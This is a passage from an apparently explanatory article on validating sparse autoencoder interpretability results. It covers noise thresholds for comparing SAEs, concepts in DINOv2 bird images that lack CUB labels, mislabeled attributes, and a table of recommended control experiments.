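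These thresholds help in interpreting the results for partly random SAEs, if the noise in those results is similar. For automated interpretability, Chanin found a threshold of 0.016, so the gap between 0.88 and 0.90 is just large enough to be reliable. For detection with one latent, the threshold was 0.035, so the gap between the best baseline (0.692) and the trained SAE (0.721) is slightly too small to be reliable.

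Chanin also followed four SAEs through training. When the tests deleted 500 latents, scores for targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal fell as training went on, so both tests would rank a barely trained SAE above a finished one. He then compared four variants of one Matryoshka design, each trained with three seeds. Only 7 of 34 measures distinguished the variants with confidence, and four of those 7 measured reconstruction.

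Vision studies face the same risk when they rank SAEs that differ only slightly. In the DINOv2 results for birds, for example, the Matryoshka SAE's matching score peaked at 256 latents, dropped sharply at 512 and partly recovered at larger sizes. Training each size with several seeds would show whether dictionary size causes this pattern.

### Concepts without a label

A latent can only match a concept that someone has labeled, and better statistics cannot remove this limit. DINOv2's position concepts and "Elsewhere" concepts have no counterpart among CUB's attributes, so they would not add to the matching score, even though some of them matter for classification. Other patterns may have no everyday name. Klotz and colleagues suggest that some unmatched latents represent low-level or background patterns that are important for the model.

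The labels can also be wrong or too specific. For "orange upperparts", three of the four strongest images show birds that are orange underneath, so the latents probably represent orange regardless of where it appears on the bird. For "striped breast", one of the strongest images shows stripes but lacks the label. The group matched to "purple underparts" failed completely, probably because very few photographs show such birds.

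A low matching score is therefore weak evidence that a latent is meaningless. If a latent scores high and also responds as expected to edits, that is fairly strong evidence that it detects the labeled attribute. Klotz and colleagues propose generating labels with a vision-language model, which would cover more concepts, but only those that can be described in words. To test other concepts, a researcher can show people example images without naming the concept and ask them to predict which new images activate the latent.

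### Controls for a sound validation

Korznikov and colleagues recommend training the partly random SAEs with the same data and settings as the SAE under study, using several seeds, and reporting the gap for each measure separately. Together with the other tests, this gives the following set of controls:

| Control | What it checks |
|---|---|
| An untrained SAE of the same size and sparsity | whether chance matches explain the score |
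| SAEs with random atoms or a random encoder | whether the score requires that part to be learned |
| The same SAE design on an untrained backbone or on noise images | whether the concepts reflect what the backbone learned about photographs |
| A supervised classifier on the same activations | how much information about the concept the SAE could have isolated |
| Pairs of images that differ in one property, including unrelated ones | whether the latent responds to the concept or to something that occurs with it |
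| Several training runs and repeated scoring | whether differences between SAEs exceed the noise |
| A second similarity model and human judges | whether the result depends on one model's idea of similarity |
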